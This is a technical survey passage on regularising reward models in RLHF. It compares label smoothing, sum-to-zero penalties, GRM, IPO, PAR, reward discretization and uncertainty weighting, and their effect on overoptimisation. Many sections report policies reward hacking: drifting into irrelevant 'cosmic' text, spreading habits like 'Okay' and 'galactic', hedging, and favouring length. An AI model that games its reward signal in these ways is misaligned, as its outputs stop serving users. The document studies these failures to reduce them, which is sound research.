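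Penalising the sum of the two scores in a pair limits margins when the same response appears in several pairs. If annotators rank three responses A, B and C, the sums A + B, B + C and A + C can all be zero only if every score is zero. With η = 0.01 and one label for each pair, the scores that minimise the loss are 2.86, 0 and −2.86. The penalty therefore gives some protection on datasets built from rankings, such as InstructGPT's, but none on datasets in which each response appears only once.

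Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* credits Eisenstein and colleagues for the penalty. TRL's reward-model trainer leaves it off by default, and the documentation's example sets the coefficient to 0.01. In the *reward config* for EasyDeL, another training library, the penalty is on by default with a coefficient of 0.1. EasyDeL also turns dropout off by default and recommends this for reward models, so users who want noise in the margin have to turn dropout back on.

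### Centring the whole batch

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, apply the idea to a batch. Their method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds this term to the ordinary loss:

λ · (average of all the scores in the batch)²

They motivate it by explaining where large margins come from. A reward model's score is the dot product of its hidden state (the vector that the network computes for a response) and a weight vector called the reward head. The score therefore equals the head's length times the hidden state's length times the cosine of the angle between them. In their experiments, the head's length began near 1 and stayed there. Early in training, the two hidden states in a pair are almost the same, so the head's gradient is small, and later the gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

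If the head doesn't grow, the hidden states have to move apart to widen the margin. Hong and colleagues measured the distance between the two hidden states in each pair during training, and found that its average and spread both kept increasing. They argue that uneven hidden-state lengths are the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar responses, and that BSR reduces this unevenness.

The formula gives little reason to expect this. The table compares three penalties, before they are multiplied by the coefficient, on a batch of 128 pairs. One pair has the scores shown, and every other score is zero.

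| Scores in the pair | Squared sum of the pair | Squared batch average (BSR) | Sum of squared scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 and −50 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| +3 and +2 | 25 | 0.0004 | 13 |
| +100 and 0 | 10,000 | 0.15 | 10,000 |

A pair with scores of +50 and −50 has a margin of 100, which is extremely overconfident, but neither centring term penalises it. BSR also barely penalises the one-sided outlier in the bottom row. At the coefficient of 0.001 that Hong and colleagues used in most experiments, a score of +100 adds 0.00015 to the loss. BSR does restrain a drift of all the scores in one direction.

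The gradient of the BSR formula is the same for every response in the batch, so it pushes both scores in a pair equally and doesn't change the margin. Hong and colleagues say that their penalty targets extreme scores, and they give a gradient proportional to each response's own score. That gradient belongs to a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which would pull +50 and −50 back towards zero. If their code follows the BSR formula, any effect on margins has to come through the weights that all the scores share.

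### Tests with unseen prompts and unseen writers

BSR did improve results, though mostly by small amounts. Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward model. They trained on 51,200 pairs of responses written by 17 language models, then tested under four conditions that combined seen or unseen prompts with responses from the same 17 models or from four new ones. The measure is accuracy in the first condition and Kendall's τ in the rest. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, and a rise of 0.02 means that one more pair in a hundred is in the right order. The table shows the change from the ordinary loss to BSR for the two larger reward models:

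| Prompts | Models that wrote the responses | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Same | 84.8% → 84.9% | 85.0% → 85.4% |
| New | Same | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.705 → 0.720 |
| Seen | New | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.592 → 0.599 |
| New | New | 0.609 → 0.631 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the gain in τ was never more than 0.002. New writers were a harder test than new prompts, and BSR only slightly narrowed the gap between the two.

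A hinge loss, max(0, m − d), stops widening the margin d once it reaches a chosen value m, and it performed about as well as the ordinary loss. A normalised loss divides the margin by √(r_w² + r_l²), which caps predictions at about 80%. It came last in all 16 comparisons (four models under four conditions), which suggests that capping confidence does not by itself improve ranking.

The third loss adds separate terms that push the preferred score above zero and the rejected score below it. It did worse than the ordinary loss in all 16 comparisons. This loss also favours pairs whose scores sum to zero, so centring alone cannot explain BSR's gains. The result supports the view that spreading scores further apart is harmful, but none of the experiments directly penalised the spread of the hidden-state lengths.

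### Harder pairs and shorter answers

Hong and colleagues report a gain of more than 5% on complex tasks in RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses as well as their content. The gain is limited to hard pairs. In these the worse response has the more elaborate style, while in easy pairs the better response does. The table gives accuracy in per cent for reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B:

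| BSR coefficient | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

As the penalty increases, accuracy rises by 7.9 points on hard pairs and falls by 6.5 on easy pairs, with no change overall. We would expect this from a model that relies less on style. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the resulting policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it, so the trade may still be worth making. The ordinary model in the top row was another group's published checkpoint, but a difference in training recipes probably doesn't explain the pattern, since the model with the weakest penalty scored almost the same as the ordinary one.

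They then trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the ordinary reward model and another on the one with a coefficient of 0.001. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| BSR reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The answers became 40% shorter than before reinforcement learning, a large effect that fits the RM-Bench results. The "7% increase in win rate" is relative to the ordinary model's 8.41%, so the gain is 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

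The two reward models also differed in scale. During policy training, the plotted rewards span about 6 points for the ordinary model and 2 for the BSR model, but both policies used the same KL coefficient of 0.05. The same KL penalty is more restrictive when rewards differ less, so some of the difference between the policies may come from the scale of the rewards rather than from a more accurate reward model.

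### Keeping the features of a language model

Yang and colleagues, who found no consistent gain from label smoothing, proposed a penalty on the network's features instead of its scores. A reward model usually starts as a language model whose output layer, which predicts the next token, is replaced by a reward head with random weights. Earlier work on fine-tuning had found that a random head distorts the pretrained features in the first steps of training, which hurts performance on unfamiliar data.

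Their generalizable reward model (GRM) keeps both output layers on top of the same hidden states. The loss is

(1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss

The number α sets the balance between the preference loss and the text-generation loss. Yang and colleagues tried three text-generation losses: DPO, DPO without a reference model, and a loss that only raises the probability of the preferred response. The last took the least compute and was the most reliable with little data. It also keeps shaping the features throughout training, long after the preference loss has faded, because the probability of a whole response is tiny.

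The combined loss comes from a contest in which the reward model must do well against a policy that exploits it. In the derivation, an exact formula ties the policy to the reward model, but the practical method drops the formula and has the two share only hidden states. The derivation therefore explains the choice of losses but does not guarantee resistance to reward hacking.

The results come from the same tests as the label-smoothing comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent for reward models based on Gemma 2B:

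| Pairs and method | Held-out pairs | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000, ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| 40,000, three models combined | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| 40,000, GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| 400,000, ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| 400,000, three models combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
| 400,000, GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 70.8 |

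GRM helped most with unfamiliar data and small training sets. On Mistral 7B with 40,000 pairs, it reached 78.4% on RewardBench, compared with 72.1% for label smoothing and 76.3% for an ordinary model trained on ten times as many pairs.

A model with completely frozen Gemma features and a new head trained on 400,000 pairs scored 63.8% on held-out pairs, 8 points below the ordinary model. The features need to change for the new task, but not so much that the model loses what it learned in pretraining.

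GRM also held up under heavier selection. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a gold reward model, then used them to pick the best of up to 405 responses. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the responses GRM picked averaged a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model. When they flipped 25% of the labels at random and used a smaller model, GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not decline much afterwards. But random flips are the easiest kind of noise to resist, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators' errors may behave differently.

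### Why near-certain preferences defeat the KL penalty

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy near its starting point even when the reward model is wrong. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that it fails when preferences look certain. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(d/β).
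2. In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of p corresponds to a margin of log(p/(1−p)), which goes to infinity as p approaches 1.
3. If p is exactly 1, the best policy therefore never gives the worse response, whatever the value of β. A larger β slows the approach to this limit but cannot change it.
4. Small datasets make preferences look certain when they are not. If 80% of people prefer a response, it wins a single comparison 80% of the time and three in a row 51% of the time.
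5. A method that fits such data exactly will therefore drop responses that many people prefer, and the KL penalty won't prevent it.

The first three steps are mathematically sound, and the problem begins well before complete certainty. Raising the preference probability from 99% to 99.66% widens the reward margin as much as raising it from 50% to 75%, although the first change hardly matters to anyone choosing between the responses.

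The fifth step depends on fitting the data exactly, which no finite training run does. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping helps. They also explain that RLHF with a separate reward model suffers less than DPO because the reward model is underfitted in practice, so its margins stay finite and the KL penalty remains effective. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same explanation, describing the learned reward function as a source of regularisation that DPO removes. Loss collapse in the reward model therefore removes this protection from RLHF.

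Ruling out a response is sometimes correct, as with a wrong answer to a sum. The argument against doing so is strongest for matters of taste where each comparison has a single label, because the preference looks certain only because one label was collected.

### A squared loss with a fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). They make the policy maximise the probability that people prefer its responses, in place of a reward that can be infinite. A probability never exceeds 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. For labelled pairs, this leads to the loss

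(h − 1/(2τ))²

Here h is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, as in DPO, and τ is the KL coefficient. The IPO loss is smallest when h equals 1/(2τ) and rises if h grows further. DPO's reward margin is the KL coefficient times h, so the IPO loss is smallest at a reward margin of 0.5, whatever the value of τ.

When two responses start out equally likely and everyone prefers the same one, DPO produces a policy that always gives the preferred response. IPO produces a policy that gives it 62% of the time when τ = 1 and 99.3% of the time when τ = 0.1, so the developer can still choose how far the policy moves by setting τ.

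In one experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO and IPO on three labels that ranked A above B, B above C and A above C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged on always choosing A at every value of τ, while IPO stayed closer to the starting policy as τ increased. Solving the IPO loss for τ = 1 gives probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% for A, B and C. All their experiments were toy problems like this one, and they left language models to future work.

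The squared loss is more sensitive to wrong labels than the ordinary loss. Its gradient grows in proportion to the distance from the target, so a label that contradicts a margin of 5 pulls 11 times as hard as a label on a pair with no margin, compared with twice as hard under the ordinary loss. A few contradictory labels can therefore override a well-supported preference in the policy more easily. The squared loss also sets the same target for every uncontradicted pair, however close or clear the true preference is.

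### The best margin under each method, and which methods combine

The table gives the best margin for an isolated pair with a single label and for one with many labels split 75 to 25. IPO's margins are in the units of DPO's implicit reward.

| Method | One label | Many labels, 75–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | infinite | 1.10 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Squared scores, λ = 0.01 | 3.36 | 1.04 |
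| Squared sum of the pair | infinite | 1.10 |
| BSR | infinite | 1.10 |
| GRM | no limit in the loss | 1.10 |
| Hinge loss | m or more | m |
| IPO | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Label smoothing and the squared-score penalty both keep the margin on the single label finite, but the squared-score penalty distorts the well-measured preference less. The centring penalties and GRM do not change the optimal margin, so any benefit comes from what the network learns while training towards it. A developer who uses only centring penalties and GRM still has to stop training early.

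Label smoothing does not conflict with the squared-sum penalty, because label smoothing sets the difference between the two scores and the penalty sets their sum. At ε = 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the preferred response scores +1.10 and the rejected one −1.10. GRM should also work with any change to the preference loss, because it adds a separate task, but Yang and colleagues tested it only as an alternative to label smoothing.

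Penalties on squared scores need more care, because they shrink margins that smoothing has already reduced. With ε = 0.1, adding a penalty with λ = 0.1 lowers the best margin on a single label from 2.20 to 1.24. In IPO, smoothing the labels at ε = 0.1 only multiplies the target by 0.8, the same effect as raising τ by a quarter.

A squared-score penalty may be most useful when combined with the unbiased loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which corrects for wrong labels but keeps falling as the margin grows. At ε = 0.1, adding the penalty gives a single label a finite best margin of 12.5 with λ = 0.01 and 2.2 with λ = 0.1. A centring penalty would not limit the margin, because it could still grow indefinitely while the scores summed to zero.

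## What regularising the reward model does to policy training and reward hacking

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), so limiting one inflated reward can change the policy a great deal. Suppose that β is 1, the starting policy gives a certain flawed response 0.1% of the time, and every other response has a reward of 0. If the reward model has memorised a wrong label and scores the flawed response at 10, the response's new probability is

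0.001 · e^10 / (0.001 · e^10 + 0.999) = 0.957

The policy now gives the flawed response about 96% of the time. With label smoothing at ε = 0.05, the margin that minimises the loss is 2.94, which multiplies the odds of the flawed response by 19 instead of 22,000. The policy then gives that response about 2% of the time.

### How a weaker KL penalty undoes the cap

The flawed response takes half of the policy once its reward reaches β · log(999), or 6.9β. A smaller β lowers this threshold, and the cap soon lies above it:

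| β | Share of the policy at a reward of 10 | Share at a reward of 2.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 96% | 2% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 27% |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Developers often use much smaller coefficients than these. At the 0.001 that Anthropic's researchers used, a reward lead of 0.007 would be enough for the flawed response to receive half of the policy's probability. Real policies don't reach this optimum because training stops first, so the number of training steps accounts for much of the limit on policy change that the formula attributes to β.

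The cap also does not apply to responses unlike the training data. If the network scores one of these at 20 and the starting policy would produce it once in a million attempts, the best policy with β = 1 produces it 99.8% of the time.

### Uniform shrinking and changes in spacing

Dividing every reward by the same number is equivalent to raising β, but label smoothing shrinks large margins more than small ones. To see the difference, add a good response to the example, with a starting probability of 10% and a reward of 2 that many labels support:

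| Treatment of the rewards | Flawed response's reward | Good response's reward | Flawed share | Good share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 93% | 3% |
| Divide every reward by 3.4 | 2.94 | 0.59 | 2% | 16% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 2.94 | 1.68 | 1% | 37% |

Both treatments nearly eliminate the flawed response, but smoothing lets the policy learn much more from the good one.

Some training algorithms cancel uniform shrinking altogether. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and turns each reward into an advantage, the weight that the response gets in the policy update:

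advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The KL penalty is a separate term in GRPO's objective, so shrinking the rewards doesn't change the balance between the advantages and the penalty either.

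If a group contains the flawed response, the good one and two with a reward of 0, the advantages are as follows:

| Rewards in the group | Flawed response | Good response | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 0, 0 | 1.70 | −0.24 | −0.73 |
| 2.94, 0.59, 0, 0 (divided by 3.4) | 1.70 | −0.24 | −0.73 |
| 2.94, 1.68, 0, 0 (smoothed) | 1.44 | 0.42 | −0.93 |

In the first two rows, the flawed response raises the mean reward so much that training makes the good response less likely. Smoothing corrects this by changing the relative spacing of the rewards, but it doesn't change their order, so training still reinforces the flawed response most.

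The cancellation depends on dividing by the standard deviation, which some developers leave out. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) only subtracts the group mean, so the size of the rewards still affects training. It also matters in PPO as Fu and colleagues use it, because there the KL penalty is part of the reward. But in any of these algorithms, a developer can get the effect of uniform shrinking by adjusting the KL coefficient or the learning rate. A change to the reward model is therefore worth making only if it alters the order of responses or the relative spacing of their scores.

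### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

Testing whether such changes help requires a measure of true quality that the policy isn't trained on. Asking people to judge every checkpoint would be expensive, so in 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the people with a fixed gold reward model. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a smaller proxy reward model learns from the labels, and the policy learns from the proxy. The researchers plotted the gold reward against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point and found that the gold reward first rises roughly with the square root of the divergence, then levels off and falls.

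In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy for one pass over 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

The highest gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. This curve fitted the smallest proxy very well (R² = 0.992), but growth with the logarithm itself fitted almost as well (0.990). The same curve still fitted well when Aouad and colleagues added label noise by drawing labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which made 33.6% of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking.

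Their theory also limits what any regulariser can achieve. In a simplified model with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The bound holds however the developer fits the reward model, so regularisation can bring a policy closer to the limit but never past it. It also implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data. However, the model treats each response's quality as independent of every other's, so labels reveal nothing about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalise to new responses, and the bound may be too pessimistic for them.

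Gold-model experiments treat the gold model's biases as the truth, so if it favours long answers, a policy that writes longer ones appears to improve. The experiments do reveal errors from limited data, a small proxy or random label flips. Softening is best at reducing these errors, so the experiments may overstate how much regularisation helps.

Choosing checkpoints by their scores can also inflate the reported results. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) associates larger policies and larger judging models with higher gold scores, but it covers only 16 configurations and uses the same learned evaluator to pick their best checkpoints and to produce the gold scores.

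Baldo and colleagues instead use an outside benchmark. If the benchmark score falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, they treat this as the sign of reward hacking.

### Bounding the reward during policy training

Developers can also limit the reward after the reward model has produced its score. Fu and colleagues call their version Preference As Reward (PAR). The policy's reward is

average of σ(r − r_ref)

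where r is the score of the policy's response and each r_ref is the score of a response that the starting policy gave to the same prompt. This is the reward model's predicted probability that the new response would beat an old one, much like the reward in the *GRAM* experiments. Raising the lead from 0 to 2 increases the reward by 0.38, but raising it from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007, so the policy has little reason to chase extreme scores.

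Fu and colleagues trained policies based on Gemma 2 2B with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.005. DeepSeek-V3 compared the answers with those of the starting policy. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one epoch, and at the checkpoint that had done best on a separate test set:

| Method | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
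| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Reward model with a penalty on squared scores | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Clipping rewards to one standard deviation from the mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Combining the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Ordinary PPO collapsed completely. When asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, its policy wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "cosmic threads". At their best checkpoints, all the methods were about equally good, so PAR helps by keeping a good policy from deteriorating rather than by producing a better one. This is useful to a developer who can't tell exactly when to stop training. PAR also maintained its performance over a second epoch, while the methods that rescaled rewards or combined reward models did not. The paper's abstract reports that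 PAR leads by at least five percentage points, but its lead over the rescaling method is 3.8 points with the length adjustment and 4.4 without.

The second row is the most relevant to reward-model regularisation. Its penalty coefficient was 0.005, so the regularised loss on an isolated training pair is lowest at a margin of 3.9. Keeping the margin finite did not prevent reward hacking. With a KL coefficient of 0.005, a reward lead of 0.035 is enough for a response with a starting probability of 0.1% to receive half of the optimal policy's probability.

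PAR doesn't remove the incentive to exploit errors either. It would give the flawed response from the earlier example a reward of almost 1 and the good response 0.88. At the same KL coefficient, the best policy multiplies the odds of the flawed response over the good one by about 20 billion. Fu and colleagues accept that reward hacking is unavoidable if training lasts long enough.

They also compared the reward model's predicted win probability with DeepSeek-V3's judgments during training. For the methods that changed only the reward passed to the policy, the two agreed well until the prediction reached about 80%, which corresponds to a reward lead of only 1.4. Beyond that, the prediction kept rising while the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 fell. The reward model was therefore calibrated on responses from a lightly trained policy but badly overconfident on those from a heavily trained one.

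Some of the collapse may come from PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, which is harder when rewards are large. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the critic's targets, but their formula requires a discount factor below 1, and their experiments used exactly 1. They also saw no reward hacking with GRPO, which has no critic, and this is better evidence. PAR was only slightly better than ordinary GRPO, so its large advantage in the table may not carry over to developers who use GRPO.

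### Treating similar scores as equal

PAR preserves the order of any two rewards, however close, and group normalisation can turn small differences into large advantages. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that many of these differences are meaningless. They asked for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner, a question with several correct answers. One popular reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 but Robert Farah, a doubles champion, at −19.3, which was below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who won nothing that year.

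They propose two measures to replace accuracy:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the reward model scores the better of two responses higher by more than a tolerance.
- Specificity is the probability that it scores two equally good responses within that tolerance of each other.

A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and poor specificity, because most benchmarks contain few pairs of equally good responses. On RewardBench 2's questions with several correct answers, four well-known reward models had discriminative ability between 93% and 99% but specificity between 35% and 45%.

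Their remedy needs no further training of the reward model. For each group of responses, it works as follows:

1. Score every response four times with 2% dropout. The spread of the four scores estimates how uncertain the model is.
2. Calculate the probability that the rewards of each two responses differ by less than a chosen amount.
3. Group the responses so that every two in a group are probably within that amount of each other.
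4. Replace the scores with the ranks of their groups, such as 1, 2 and 3.

Replacing rewards with ranks also limits the effect of outliers. Suppose four responses to a prompt get rewards of 10, 2, 0 and 0. The 10 raises the mean to 3, so under GRPO the good response with a reward of 2 gets an advantage of −0.24. If the rewards are replaced with ranks of 3, 2, 1 and 1, its advantage rises to 0.30.

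Grouping makes reward models somewhat worse at telling good answers from bad. For GRM, the reward model of Yang and colleagues that also learns to generate text, specificity rose from 41% to 79%, but discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%. On RewardBench 2's measure, which requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one, GRM fell from 83% to 35%.

Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on a mixture of prompts, using the original and the grouped rewards. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH, a mathematics test, averaged over three runs. The model scored 47.2% before training.

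| Reward model | β = 0.01, original → grouped | β = 0.05, original → grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 51.9 → 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9 | 48.5 → 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |

Grouping helped most where the original rewards damaged the policy, and made little difference where they worked. Across three tests, the paper reports improvements of more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and no significant declines. The claim of no significant declines is generous for Skywork V2 at β = 0.05, where one of the three grouped runs collapsed. The result fell from 51.6% to 33.4%, but the runs varied too much for the fall to count as significant.

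### Giving less weight to uncertain scores

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model's scores but reduces the influence of uncertain ones. The paper illustrates the problem with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A verbose answer full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20, and a concise, useful answer scores 8. The group mean is 9, so GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the verbose one +1.66.

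Their reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response and uses the median as the score. They widen the ranges until these cover the true ratings of about 90% of held-out examples. A wide range then counts as noise, and the response's advantage is multiplied by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The signal variance is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise. A response loses little of its influence if its range is narrow and most of it if its range is very wide. If the average noise exceeds the variance of the group's rewards, every advantage in the group shrinks towards zero.

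Scores with narrower ranges were more reliable. Pan and colleagues selected the half of each test set with the narrowest ranges and measured how well the scores explained the true ratings. On the HelpSteer dataset, R² was 0.54 for this half and 0.36 for a random half. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 0.99 and 0.85, respectively.

Pan and colleagues also say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but none of their experiments trains a policy. They leave that for future work. The method most needs to be right when policy training produces responses unlike the calibration data, but they warn that the ranges may be unreliable in that case.

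### Errors from chance and errors that most labels share

Softening labels helps against random mistakes, because most other labels contradict them, but it does little about a bias that most annotators share. Suppose two responses are equally good, but annotators choose the longer one 70% of the time. Given many labels, the ordinary loss gives the longer response a reward 0.85 higher than the shorter one. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces this gap to 0.66. The unbiased loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which treats some minority labels as errors, increases it to 1.10. More data would make the estimate of each gap more precise but would not remove the bias.

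A bias can also add up to more than any cap on the reward gap within a single pair. If the reward model learns to add 0.85 for every doubling of length, a response 16 times as long gains 3.4. With smoothing, it still gains 2.7.

The label errors in Chowdhury and colleagues' movie-review experiment and Zhu and colleagues' test of iterative data smoothing were random, so those policy results don't show how well softening labels works against a bias the labels share. Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation looks more promising. Its policy gave shorter answers, which suggests that a regulariser acting on the network's shared weights can reduce a bias towards length without correcting any labels.

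Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately biased their labels. In 80% of the training pairs, the preferred response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 20%, both were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A policy trained on the resulting reward model first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more and more. It eventually answered a riddle with "You could be a Casino possibly". When the researchers grouped similar rewards, the policy hedged less and kept its gains in following instructions.

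Grouping worked here because hedging affected the reward less than correctness did. The theory behind it assumes that the bias is smaller than half the gap between adjacent quality levels. A bias that grows with every added word or phrase will eventually exceed that limit.

Baldo and colleagues show that a pattern can spread to most of a model's outputs when nothing penalises it. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing stories. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. During training, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

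Their method, Dynalize, corrects such patterns one at a time. Every five steps, a second language model reads a sample of responses, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one new penalty. A judge model then subtracts 0.5 from a response's reward for each penalised habit it displays. The table gives scores on an outside benchmark for each task:

| Training | Counselling, best → final | Stories, best → final |
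|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 → 3.37 | 58.9 → 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 → 3.80 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline, but didn't prevent it. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the counselling reward model on the habits they had found, and policies trained on the new version still hacked it. The experiment doesn't show whether the habits came from the psychologists' labels or from how the network generalised. Either way, if every label had been softened, the reward model would still have given higher scores to the same habits.

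### Flatter rewards can slow learning

Regularisation can also go too far. A policy learns by comparing its own responses, so if the reward model gives them nearly equal scores, the policy has little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

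Here the reward variance is the variance of the scores across the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Dividing every reward by 3.4 cuts the variance by a factor of about 12, which raises this minimum time by a factor of 2.3. The theorem applies even to a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

They tested this with a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the true reward. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. A sixth had the same ranking as the true reward, but with less separation between the scores. The table shows three of the six, along with the true reward:

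| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with less separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained on the flattened reward improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. But with longer training, policies trained on the learned models stopped improving sooner, and their true reward sometimes fell.

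This is a valid objection to heavy regularisation, but it doesn't apply when regularisation shrinks all scores uniformly and the training algorithm rescales rewards. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them, so the variances in the table reflect how the scores were spaced. Limiting an outlier can improve that spacing. In the earlier group of four responses, smoothing increased the gap between the good response and the mediocre ones from 0.5 to 1.4 standard deviations.

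When the size of rewards matters, as in PPO with a KL penalty in the reward, a developer can make up for smaller rewards by lowering the penalty coefficient β. This speeds up learning but restores the incentive to exploit the reward model's errors, so the developer has to choose between faster learning and less reward hacking.

Viswanathan and colleagues add that score variance between good and bad responses helps the policy, but variance among equally good responses leads it to learn irrelevant habits.

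An experiment in Li, Fu and Guo (2026), *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, compares indiscriminate shrinking with a selective kind. The simple version moves every reward a fraction α of the way towards its group's mean. The selective version, GraphAE, moves rewards towards those of similar responses, judging similarity by the reward model's hidden states. The table gives results for a policy based on Qwen2.5 7B and trained with GRPO:

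| Treatment of the rewards | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.84 |
| Towards the group mean, α = 0.3 | 36.4% | 7.82 |
| Towards the group mean, α = 0.5 | 35.1% | 7.74 |
| Towards the group mean, α = 0.7 | 34.5% | 7.64 |
| Towards similar responses (GraphAE) | 42.9% | 7.85 |

Strong shrinking towards the mean made the policy worse. This is surprising if the experiment used the GRPO formula that the paper gives for GraphAE, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Shrinking multiplies every difference between rewards by 1 − α, and the division should cancel that factor. Another formula in the paper leaves out the division. If the experiment used that one, α = 0.7 would reduce every advantage by 70% and make the KL penalty more than three times as strong relative to the advantages, which would explain the decline. Otherwise, the decline may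 be chance variation between training runs.

The result for GraphAE doesn't depend on this question, because GraphAE changes the relative spacing of rewards and sometimes their order. In a sample of 120 groups, it reversed the order of 6% of pairs. When Li and colleagues randomly reassigned the hidden states among the responses, the policy did worse than with ordinary GRPO. The gain therefore came from information in the reward model, and reducing the variance alone wasn't enough. But if the reward model overrates a whole family of similar responses, averaging their rewards won't correct the error.

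### Why ranking accuracy predicts policies poorly

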